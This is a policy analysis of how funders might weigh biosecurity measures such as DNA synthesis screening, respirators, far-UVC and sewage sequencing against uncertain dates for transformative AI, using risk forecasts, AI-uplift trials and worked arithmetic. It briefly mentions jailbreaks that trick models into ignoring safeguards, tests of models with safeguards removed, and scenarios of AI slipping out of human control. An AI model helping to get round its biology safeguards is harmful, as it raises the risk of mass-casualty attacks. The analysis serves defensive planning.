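# Choosing biosecurity interventions when transformative AI may arrive soon or late

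## What is being chosen, and why AI's arrival date matters

Biosecurity is the work of preventing outbreaks that people cause and limiting the harm when prevention fails. Governments and philanthropic foundations fund it, but none can afford every measure. The same money could help companies check orders for synthetic DNA, fill warehouses with masks, put germ-killing lamps in schools and offices, or pay laboratories to search sewage for unfamiliar viruses. How useful each measure is depends partly on when *transformative AI* arrives. This is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research. It could be two years away or twenty. *Early arrival* means within about three years, and *late arrival* means after ten years or more.

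### Engineered pandemics

Most pandemics on record arose naturally, and natural pandemics have some limits. Evolution favours strains that spread well, and whether they kill is largely incidental. Humanity has also survived hundreds of thousands of years of natural disease, so the yearly chance of a natural pandemic wiping it out must be very small. Neither argument applies to an engineered pandemic, which begins with a pathogen that people have altered or built. Someone who wants to do harm can select for more harmful traits and try to get around existing medicines, as Soviet weapons scientists did when they worked on antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

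Deliberate biological attacks have been rare, probably because most of the few people who wanted to carry them out lacked the skill. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of biological threats, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that this protection is weakening. They say that AI help with biological knowledge and design, cheaper DNA synthesis and sequencing, and laboratory automation together bring capabilities that once required a state programme within reach of new actors.

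*Uplift* is the usual term for the increase in what a person can do because of AI help. It can come from a general chatbot or from a *biological AI model*, one trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences and used for prediction or design. Either may be an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run or alter the model, and that its developer cannot recall it after release.

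### Mirror bacteria, the extreme case

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their DNA and RNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. None exists, and evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and all the molecules would have to flip at once. A laboratory might one day be able to make one.

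*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) examines what would follow if someone built a mirror cell. Some of the 38 scientists who wrote it had long hoped to build one, and most were initially sceptical about the danger. They worry first about the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells need for recognition, and they do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly get through the skin, gut and lungs, and the body clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants.

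Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. The bacteria could therefore persist in soil and water and repeatedly expose people. People can protect themselves from even a severe influenza by staying away from the sick, but that would not protect them from bacteria in the environment. Adamala and colleagues think that mirror antibiotics and similar countermeasures could give some local protection but could never reach enough of the world's ecosystems to stop the spread. They recommend that nobody make mirror bacteria.

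All of this is inferred from immunology and ecology, since no mirror bacterium exists to test, and the scientists themselves describe the analysis as uncertain. In 2024 they judged that the ability to create one was at least a decade away. Two studies from RAND, an American policy research institute, give similar dates. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might manage it in ten to 30 years, and *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) cites expert estimates of the next few decades. If AI automated most research next year, these estimates would probably be far too long. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues also argue that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism is created, because containment and defence may become impossible once it exists.

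### Four kinds of measure

*Access controls* deny would-be attackers materials, equipment or AI help. In *synthesis screening*, for example, companies that sell custom DNA or RNA check orders and customers before delivery. AI developers also put safeguards on their models so that the models refuse dangerous requests.

*Physical defences* keep pathogens out of people's bodies. The main wearable one is the *elastomeric respirator*, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. Engineers rate masks by *protection factor*, the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside it. With a factor of 100, the wearer breathes in one hundredth as many particles as they would without the mask. Defences for rooms include filters, disinfecting vapours and *far-UVC*, ultraviolet light of about 200 to 235 nanometres that inactivates airborne pathogens while people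 are present.

Detection means finding an outbreak early enough to act on it. The most important method here is *metagenomic sequencing*, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for pathogens on a preset list.

*Medical countermeasures* are vaccines, drugs and diagnostics, and most of them have to wait until somebody has identified the pathogen.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues sort their recommendations by stage, from prevention and detection through attribution (working out who was responsible) to response and resilience. For a choice that depends on AI, it is more useful to sort measures by what they rely on. Access controls rely on attackers needing something that somebody else can withhold, and AI may erode that need. Respirators work because a pathogen has to get into the body to do harm, which remains true however the pathogen is designed. Respirators, air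 cleaning and metagenomic sequencing are largely *pathogen-agnostic*, meaning they work without anyone knowing in advance which pathogen will appear.

### Two ways the date matters

AI may help attackers before it helps defenders. Each better model makes design work on a computer easier, but defence depends mostly on physical objects and institutions. Factories have to make masks, electricians have to hang lamps, and vaccines have to pass trials. AI can speed up the planning much sooner than it can speed up this work. The result could be a *vulnerable period*, the years in which people can make pandemic pathogens and society cannot yet reliably stop them. But AI could instead give vaccine and detection researchers substantial help before it helps ill-intentioned people, which would weaken the case for hurrying.

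Transformative AI may also end or radically change the period in which a measure is useful. In a good outcome, AI-run industry mass-produces the kind of protection that only high-containment laboratories have today, and a stockpile from 2027 becomes obsolete. In a bad one, people lose control of the AI, and pathogens are no longer the largest problem. In messier outcomes, AI does ten years of laboratory research in a few months, but the country's buildings still have the same ventilation.

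Two properties of a measure therefore matter. *Lead time* is how long the measure takes to start protecting people after it is funded. *Durability* is how well it keeps working as AI and biotechnology improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a respirator stockpile takes one year to build, and that a change in building codes takes eight years to clean the air most people breathe. If transformative AI arrives in two years and ends the vulnerable period, the stockpile will have given one year of protection and the building code none. If it arrives in twenty years, the code will have given twelve years of protection without anyone wearing a mask, and some of the respirators will have passed their shelf life.

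A measure that is quick to deploy may not stay effective for long. A developer can add a safeguard to a leading model within months, but the safeguard loses much of its value once an equally capable open-weight model appears without one.

### Current forecasts

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November 2026 that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

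The largest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the AI company Anthropic gave it unusually deep access. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In their most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%.

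Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noting that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

That is a lot to base on one estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate, though they can still take it seriously. METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

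Public evidence also suggests that AI is improving quickly. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. In its original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR on 20 November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

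Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, is at the other end, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 years to 100. Ord is forecasting AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. He wrote earlier in 2026, before METR's assessment, and might choose an earlier median today. He argues for a wide range less from any one piece of data than from lasting disagreement among informed people, many of whom are themselves very unsure. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a median of 2030 at the time for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

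Forecasters also change their minds quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated software engineering had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Before that, his dates had been drifting later. A funder who bases a five-year grant on the current median should expect that median to change several times before the grant ends.

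### What could delay arrival

Technical limits might delay transformative AI. Developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but much less well where success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. METR's November tests included some tasks of the latter kind. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

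*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run whole research programmes alone, but a much weaker reason to doubt uplift, since a person with a capable assistant does not need it to work unsupervised for a month.

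Regulators and other institutions could also slow AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Two of them set out this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with electricity and the internet. They write that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They treat this delay as something to reform, so it could become shorter.

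Slow diffusion offers only limited reassurance for pandemic defence, because vaccine makers need trials, licences and factories, while an attacker needs no regulator's approval. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, the danger could grow as fast as AI capability while defences improved only as fast as institutions allowed, leaving a long period of vulnerability.

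Deliberate pauses are the remaining possibility, and companies have begun to try small ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists, in its entries for 1 December, Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model and OpenAI's call for a slower pace, made without concrete commitments. Anthropic is also imposing a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. To turn early arrival into late arrival, a pause would have to bind every leading developer for years, and the open-weight models already in circulation would still remain there.

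## Estimating the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic as AI improves

To work out what a measure is worth, a planner needs to estimate the probability each year of the event it is meant to stop. There are too few past cases to base this on, so the available estimates come from asking people or from models whose inputs are largely judgement. These estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating different events.

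Before using a published risk estimate, a planner should check the minimum death toll for an event to be counted, whether laboratory accidents are included, and which defences are assumed. The assumed defences are easy to miss. If the estimate is based on universal screening of DNA orders, a planner who uses it as the starting risk will see no benefit from screening, because the reduction has already been counted.

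### What experts expected in 2025

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, is the largest survey on the subject. It covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

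The institute then asked how that figure would change if AI reached various capabilities by early 2026. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers diagnosing and fixing failed experiments, the median expert's figure rose to 1.5%. Most respondents thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had reached it by April 2025.

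The risk is not necessarily 1.5% a year now, because the experts who thought this result was at least five years away were probably imagining an AI that was also much better than o3 at everything else. The test also measures only answers to questions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already argued that causing harm takes more than information, because someone must also make something physical and release it.

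The institute also asked how safeguards would change the yearly risk if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, which would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk from AI. These safeguards are demanding. Governments would have to require leading models to be proprietary, with weights that nobody outside the company can download. Developers would have to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Major economies would also have to make synthesis screening compulsory.

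The 0.4% forecast assumes different laws from today's, and its closed-weights condition is not met because capable open-weight models are already in circulation. The forecast also reflects all of these safeguards together, so a planner cannot attribute the whole reduction to either screening or model safeguards.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks they worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks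 that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given no teaching except training in safety and in using AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That is too few successes to tell whether AI helps somewhat. At one end of the 95% confidence interval, AI cuts the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it, and at the other, AI multiplies that rate by 2.6. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the range still included no effect. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

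The trial is much more informative about how often novices succeed at all. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports what 77 forecasters predicted before they saw the results. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Four successes out of 77 novices is far below 27%, even allowing for chance. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, but still expected AI to double the success rate.

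Similar experts had overestimated how much AI would help beginners with lab work, which is a reason to discount the 1.5% figure from the earlier survey.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

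These changes are small for such a surprising result, but novices with chatbots are only one source of the risk. The definition also covers accidents in professional laboratories, and the trial tested nobody with real training. The changes are also small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, although the range narrowed considerably in the second round.

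### Why a 2026 trial might come out differently

AI has helped novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on the computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The usual explanation for AI's smaller effect in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

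*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the Active Site trial, suggests that this explanation is incomplete. It draws on participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having planned correctly. Only 12 of them finished, so most seemed to have failed for lack of manual skill. But the reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan going into their final attempt. On that count, up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded at the hands-on step, compared with 21% on the original count.

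Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the models. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This removes one of the reasons for the poor result in 2025, but it does not show that novices with a 2026 model would succeed. The 29 may have been the more able participants, and the rest might have failed later anyway. A trial with newer models is still to come.

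SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people can learn routine laboratory skills within weeks and that only expert judgement takes years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. More than nine in ten Active Site participants failed despite having eight weeks, so the argument is hard to accept for complete beginners working alone, though it is stronger for the many people who already have some training.

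### What developers report about the latest models

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic has since released a successor, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology safeguards on the version open to everyone.

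OpenAI's equivalent level, High, means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI put all three of its GPT-5.6 models at that level in July 2026. The label is partly a precaution, so it doesn't measure how much a model would help a novice. OpenAI had earlier applied it to a version of GPT-5 while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

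*Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card, reports a virology exercise in which participants averaged a score of 0.27 without AI and 0.68 with the company's Mythos Preview model. Participants using Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures each, compared with 6.6 for those using an older model. Planning has become easier, but the plans still contain serious errors.

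The evidence is more reassuring for new kinds of threat. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two pandemic science experts tried to get ideas for biological threats out of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. The experts found the model weak at combining known concepts into anything new. OpenAI also had outside testers measure how much of a long laboratory project the model could run alone in a simulated automated facility, and said it did not yet know what score should cause concern. If real automated facilities could do such work on request, the manual skill that the novices lacked would matter much less.

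### Turning a capability into a probability

None of these results is a yearly risk, but *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models how to convert them into one for epidemics started by a lone attacker or a very small group. Righetti estimates how many people could make a suitable virus without being stopped, what share of them would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, then multiplies these to get the yearly probability. Righetti was later a senior author of the Active Site trial.

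Righetti estimates the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic at 0.15% without further AI help. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold and the risk about sevenfold, to 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. The risk rises less than the number of capable people because Righetti assumes that the newly capable are less likely to try than trained biologists. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

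The model makes it easier to see where people disagree. The Active Site trial offers evidence about how many people could cause an epidemic, and in 2025 it found nothing close to a gain of ten percentage points. It doesn't measure how many people want to cause one, which may be the most uncertain number of all. The model leaves out governments and accidents, so it should give a lower figure than a survey about all human causes.

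Righetti also estimates severity, which the surveys leave open because "more than 100,000 deaths" could mean just over 100,000 or a billion. The central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if an attack becomes an epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

### Why extinction estimates look so different

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated a 1% to 3% chance of a biological catastrophe within our lifetimes that would threaten human survival. He gave this estimate in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

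The 1% to 3% estimate covers a lifetime, while the survey's 0.3% covers one year. Spread evenly over 50 years, 1% to 3% is about 0.02% to 0.06% a year, which is lower than the survey's figure. A yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 14% over 50 years.

The two figures also cover different events. If both are right, between one in 15 and one in five epidemics with over 100,000 deaths would threaten humanity's survival. That seems too many if most such epidemics resemble a bad influenza. Snyder-Beattie may think the overall risk is higher than the survey's experts do, or give more weight to unusual causes. He discusses state weapons programmes, AI systems that use pathogens against people, and mirror bacteria. He had put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria alone at 1% to 2%, but thinks it may now be about 0.25% because scientists have turned against making them.

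A funder who mainly wants to prevent extinction should start from a figure like his, and a health ministry counting expected deaths should start from the surveys. Adding the two estimates would count some events twice.

### Three paths for a planner

The table gives three possible paths for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They are judgements based on the estimates above and assume that defences stay as they are today, with safeguards on the leading closed models, open-weight models in circulation, and incomplete screening of DNA orders.

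| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Each year from 2030 | Total, 2027–2029 | Total, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Middle | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| High | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 13% |

The low path stays at the figure the most accurate forecasters gave after seeing the Active Site results. It suits someone who thinks the need for practical skill and the rarity of people who want to cause a pandemic will keep limiting the danger, however good AI advice becomes.

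The middle path is the most reasonable default. It starts at 0.2%, the median forecast of everyone who answered again, and rises to 0.7%, their median forecast if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. This rise is steeper than those forecasters expected. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. But they answered before the reanalysis traced part of the 2025 result to errors that newer models no longer make, and experts had already been wrong by years about when AI would match the virologists.

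The high path begins where the middle one ends and rises to the 2025 survey's 1.5%. Righetti's range goes up to 13%, so the high path is not a worst case.

A planner should not treat the choice of path and the date of transformative AI as independent. If AI automates most research by 2029, it will probably have become very good at helping with biology before then, which makes the high path more likely. Someone who expects late arrival because AI is running into technical limits has more reason to use the low path.

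Pathogen-agnostic measures also protect people from natural pandemics, which none of these paths includes. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate that the odds of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID within 25 years are about even. That is roughly 2.7% a year, more than any of the three paths. Estimates of the benefits of respirators and clean air should include this protection from natural pandemics, which screening DNA orders does not provide.

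The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the Active Site trial with current models. If about 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a planner on the middle path should move to the high path at once, because the high path's 2027 figure is the risk forecasters estimated for that result. If half succeeded with AI, the forecasters' median risk estimate would be 1.3%. A success rate of 5% to 10% with AI would support the low path, though less strongly if the trial were again too small to detect a doubling of the success rate.

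A trial with trained biologists would provide more evidence about the most likely attackers, since Righetti assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are about ten times as likely to attempt an attack as those with a first degree in science. Evidence about intent could matter just as much. A planner would have reason to move to a higher risk path if police stopped a serious plot in which AI had solved a problem that would otherwise have defeated the plotters, or if an open-weight model matched the systems that developers now release only with biology safeguards. A binding screening law in the major economies would be a reason to move to a lower path, unless the planner was using the path to estimate the value of that law.

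A few years without such an epidemic should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk, because the chance of having none from 2027 to 2029 is 99.7% on the low path and about 97% on the high path.

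## Calculating what a measure is worth under early and late arrival

With a risk path in hand, a planner can give each measure a single number. For each year of the vulnerable period, multiply that year's risk by the share of it that the measure would remove, then add up the years:

*V* = *r*₁*s*₁ + *r*₂*s*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *V* is the risk averted, *n* is the number of years the vulnerable period lasts, *r* is the risk in a given year without the measure, and *s* is the share of that risk the measure removes that year. The share is zero until the lead time has passed, then stays constant if the measure is durable and falls if it is not.

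If the risk in some year is 1% and the measure removes half of it, that year contributes 0.5 percentage points. An access control makes an epidemic less likely, whereas respirators reduce the number of people an epidemic kills, so a planner can compare the two only if *s* means the share of expected deaths that a measure prevents. On Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, each percentage point of risk averted saves 25,000 lives on average.

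Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* develops a fuller model of this kind for human extinction. An action cuts the yearly risk by a fixed fraction for a certain number of years, called its persistence. A law that the next government repeals might persist for five years, and a shield against asteroids for thousands. The model assumes that the action works at once, so the lead time is added here. It also multiplies the chances of getting through each year, which is more exact than adding the risks. A 1% yearly risk of an epidemic adds up to 15% over 15 years, but the chance of at least one epidemic is 14%, a difference that is trivial next to the uncertainty about the 1%.

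### Three invented measures

Suppose that three measures cost the same, that the risk is 1% a year, and that transformative AI ends the vulnerable period after either three or 15 years. All the figures here are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Measure | Works from | Share of risk removed | Averted in 3 years (percentage points) | Averted in 15 years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: access control | Year 2 | 50%, halving every two years | 0.85 | 1.69 |
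| B: stockpile | Year 3 | 40% | 0.40 | 5.2 |
| C: building programme | Year 7 | 60% | 0 | 5.4 |

The access control removes 50% of the risk in year 2, about 35% in year 3 and 25% in year 4. It achieves half of its 15-year total risk reduction in the first two years that it works. The stockpile removes less risk at first but keeps removing it in later years. The building programme removes no risk for six years, then removes more than either of the other two.

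Which measure to buy depends on the probability of the short period. The building programme is worth 0.2 points more than the stockpile if the period is long and 0.4 points less if it is short, so the two are equal when the chance of early arrival is one third. Below that, the building programme is the best choice. The stockpile is best from one third up to about 89%, and the access control is best above that. The second threshold is so high because the access control is worth less than half a point more than the stockpile in a short period but 3.5 points less in a long one.

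For any probability of early arrival between 20% and 50%, the stockpile and the building programme differ by no more than 0.1 points, so the thresholds matter less than they appear to. Two planners at opposite ends of that range could swap choices and lose almost nothing. Choosing the access control by mistake would lose more, because at a 50% probability it averts 1.3 points, less than half of what either of the others does.

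The access control's only weakness is that it decays. If upkeep could hold it at 50%, it would avert 1.0 point in the short period and 7.0 in the long one. It would then be the better choice under both dates, and nobody would need a forecast of AI to choose it. Over 15 years, upkeep could add about 30% to the price of the access control before the building programme became the better buy.

The two-year halving is invented, but there is reason to expect something like it. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that the cost of matching a given AI capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Keeping a fixed ability out of reach therefore requires watching more and more people and machines. This is a reason for pessimism about controls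 on AI models in particular. A control on a physical supply might stay effective for longer, if attackers still need the supply.

### When the risk rises

A constant 1% a year simplifies the calculation but is unlikely. If the middle path from the previous section stays at 0.7% a year until 2041, the access control averts 0.33 percentage points in three years and 0.91 in 15. Over the same periods, the stockpile averts 0.20 and 3.56, and the building programme averts 0 and 3.78.

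A rising risk favours the slow measure here, because more of the danger falls in the years when that measure is working. The building programme is now the best choice up to a 52% chance of early arrival, compared with 33% before.

But that calculation uses the same path for both dates. Early arrival makes the high path more likely, so it is better to pair early arrival with the high path and late arrival with the middle or low path. The table shows how much this changes the thresholds.

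| Risk if arrival is early | Risk if arrival is late | C is best if the chance of early arrival is | B is best | A is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | Constant 1% | Below 33% | 33–89% | Above 89% |
| Middle path | Middle path | Below 52% | 52–95% | Above 95% |
| High path | Middle path | Below 27% | 27–85% | Above 85% |
| High path | Low path | Below 3% | 3–42% | Above 42% |

In the last row, a long period brings so little risk that a slow measure has almost none to remove. Someone who thinks AI will either transform the world very soon or stall, and that a stall would leave attackers no better off than today, should choose the access control even at a 45% chance of early arrival. How risk depends on the arrival date can therefore matter more than the forecast of that date, but it gets far less attention.

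These figures exclude natural pandemics. Including them would raise the value of the stockpile and the building programme, especially over a long period.

### Spreading the bet over many dates

Assuming that transformative AI will arrive in exactly three or exactly 15 years is a simplification that shows the trade-off. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that a planner should use the full spread of credible dates rather than pick one. He divides the forecast that Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026 by American presidential term, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A planner who treated the most likely term as certain would have no hedge if AI came sooner and no way to benefit if it came later.

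The formula needs only one more factor to handle this. Multiply each year's contribution by *q*, the probability that the vulnerable period is still going on in that year:

*V* = *q*₁*r*₁*s*₁ + *q*₂*r*₂*s*₂ + *q*₃*r*₃*s*₃ + …

Ord's forecast has a median of 2038, so protection delivered in 2038 counts for about half its full value if the arrival of AI ends the vulnerable period. If it doesn't, *q* stays high after arrival and slow measures are worth more. The calculation therefore needs a forecast of when the vulnerable period ends, and AI's arrival date is only a guide to that.

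Planning to the median date is a common shortcut, but it can produce the wrong answer. Suppose the period is equally likely to last three, six or 30 years, and the risk is again a constant 1%. A planner who treats the median of six years as the deadline finds that the stockpile averts 1.6 points, the access control 1.4 and the building programme nothing, since it starts in year 7. Averaged over all three possibilities, the building programme averts the most, at 4.8 points, followed by the stockpile at 4.4 and the access control at 1.3. All of the building programme's value comes from the 30-year case, which planning to the median leaves out.

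Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The loss would be much larger under the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, which puts powerful AI sooner than the older Kokotajlo forecast that Ord used. A building programme also loses more than a book, because its benefits arrive year by year rather than all at once, and the later years are less likely to count.

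He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time after allowing for AI, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. In the invented example, by contrast, the building programme and the stockpile were almost equally good, so AI's arrival date could easily change the choice. If clean air removed three times as much risk as respirators for the same money, only a very confident forecast of early arrival would justify choosing the respirators.

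Ord also warns against two ways of misusing uncertainty. A minister who hears that the experts disagree may plan for whichever arrival date is most comfortable, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting and plans as if it won't. Or the minister may wait for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until it is too late to complete measures that take a long time to build.

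### Whether effort counts for more if AI comes early

So far a percentage point averted in a short period has counted as much as one averted in a long period. Some people who work on AI policy give early arrival extra weight because they think the same effort achieves more in that case.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) was an early attempt to put numbers on this. Cotton-Barratt considers how to divide AI safety work between a scenario where AI comes within 20 years and one where it comes in the five decades after that. In each scenario, the value of extra work is the probability of the scenario times the chance that the extra work solves the problem. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of success to grow with the logarithm of the total work done on it. Each extra unit then matters less as the total grows, and a problem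 with a later deadline will have received much more work by then.

A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses. Their median guesses were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that today's work would suit early AI 1.5 times as well, and that late AI would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these ratios makes extra work on early AI about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, extra work on late AI is about 1.5 times as valuable. The probabilities are now out of date, but the disagreement between the two models remains unresolved.

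Levin's essay in the newsletter Multiplier, *Timelines to what?*, is a recent version of the argument for focusing on early AI. Levin thinks the important dates are when people make the decisions that shape how AI turns out, which may be well before or after any technical milestone. The essay's rough figures come from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Levin multiplies each share by how much a person's work can achieve in that case, using 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for the two middle periods and one third for the years after 2036. After rescaling to 100%, the shares are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

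Levin illustrates this with someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective afterwards. With a deadline at the end of 2033, five years of improved work equal seven years of ordinary work. The degree is slightly better than working throughout with a spread of dates, and clearly better with the spread of decision importance. It is worse once the multipliers are applied.

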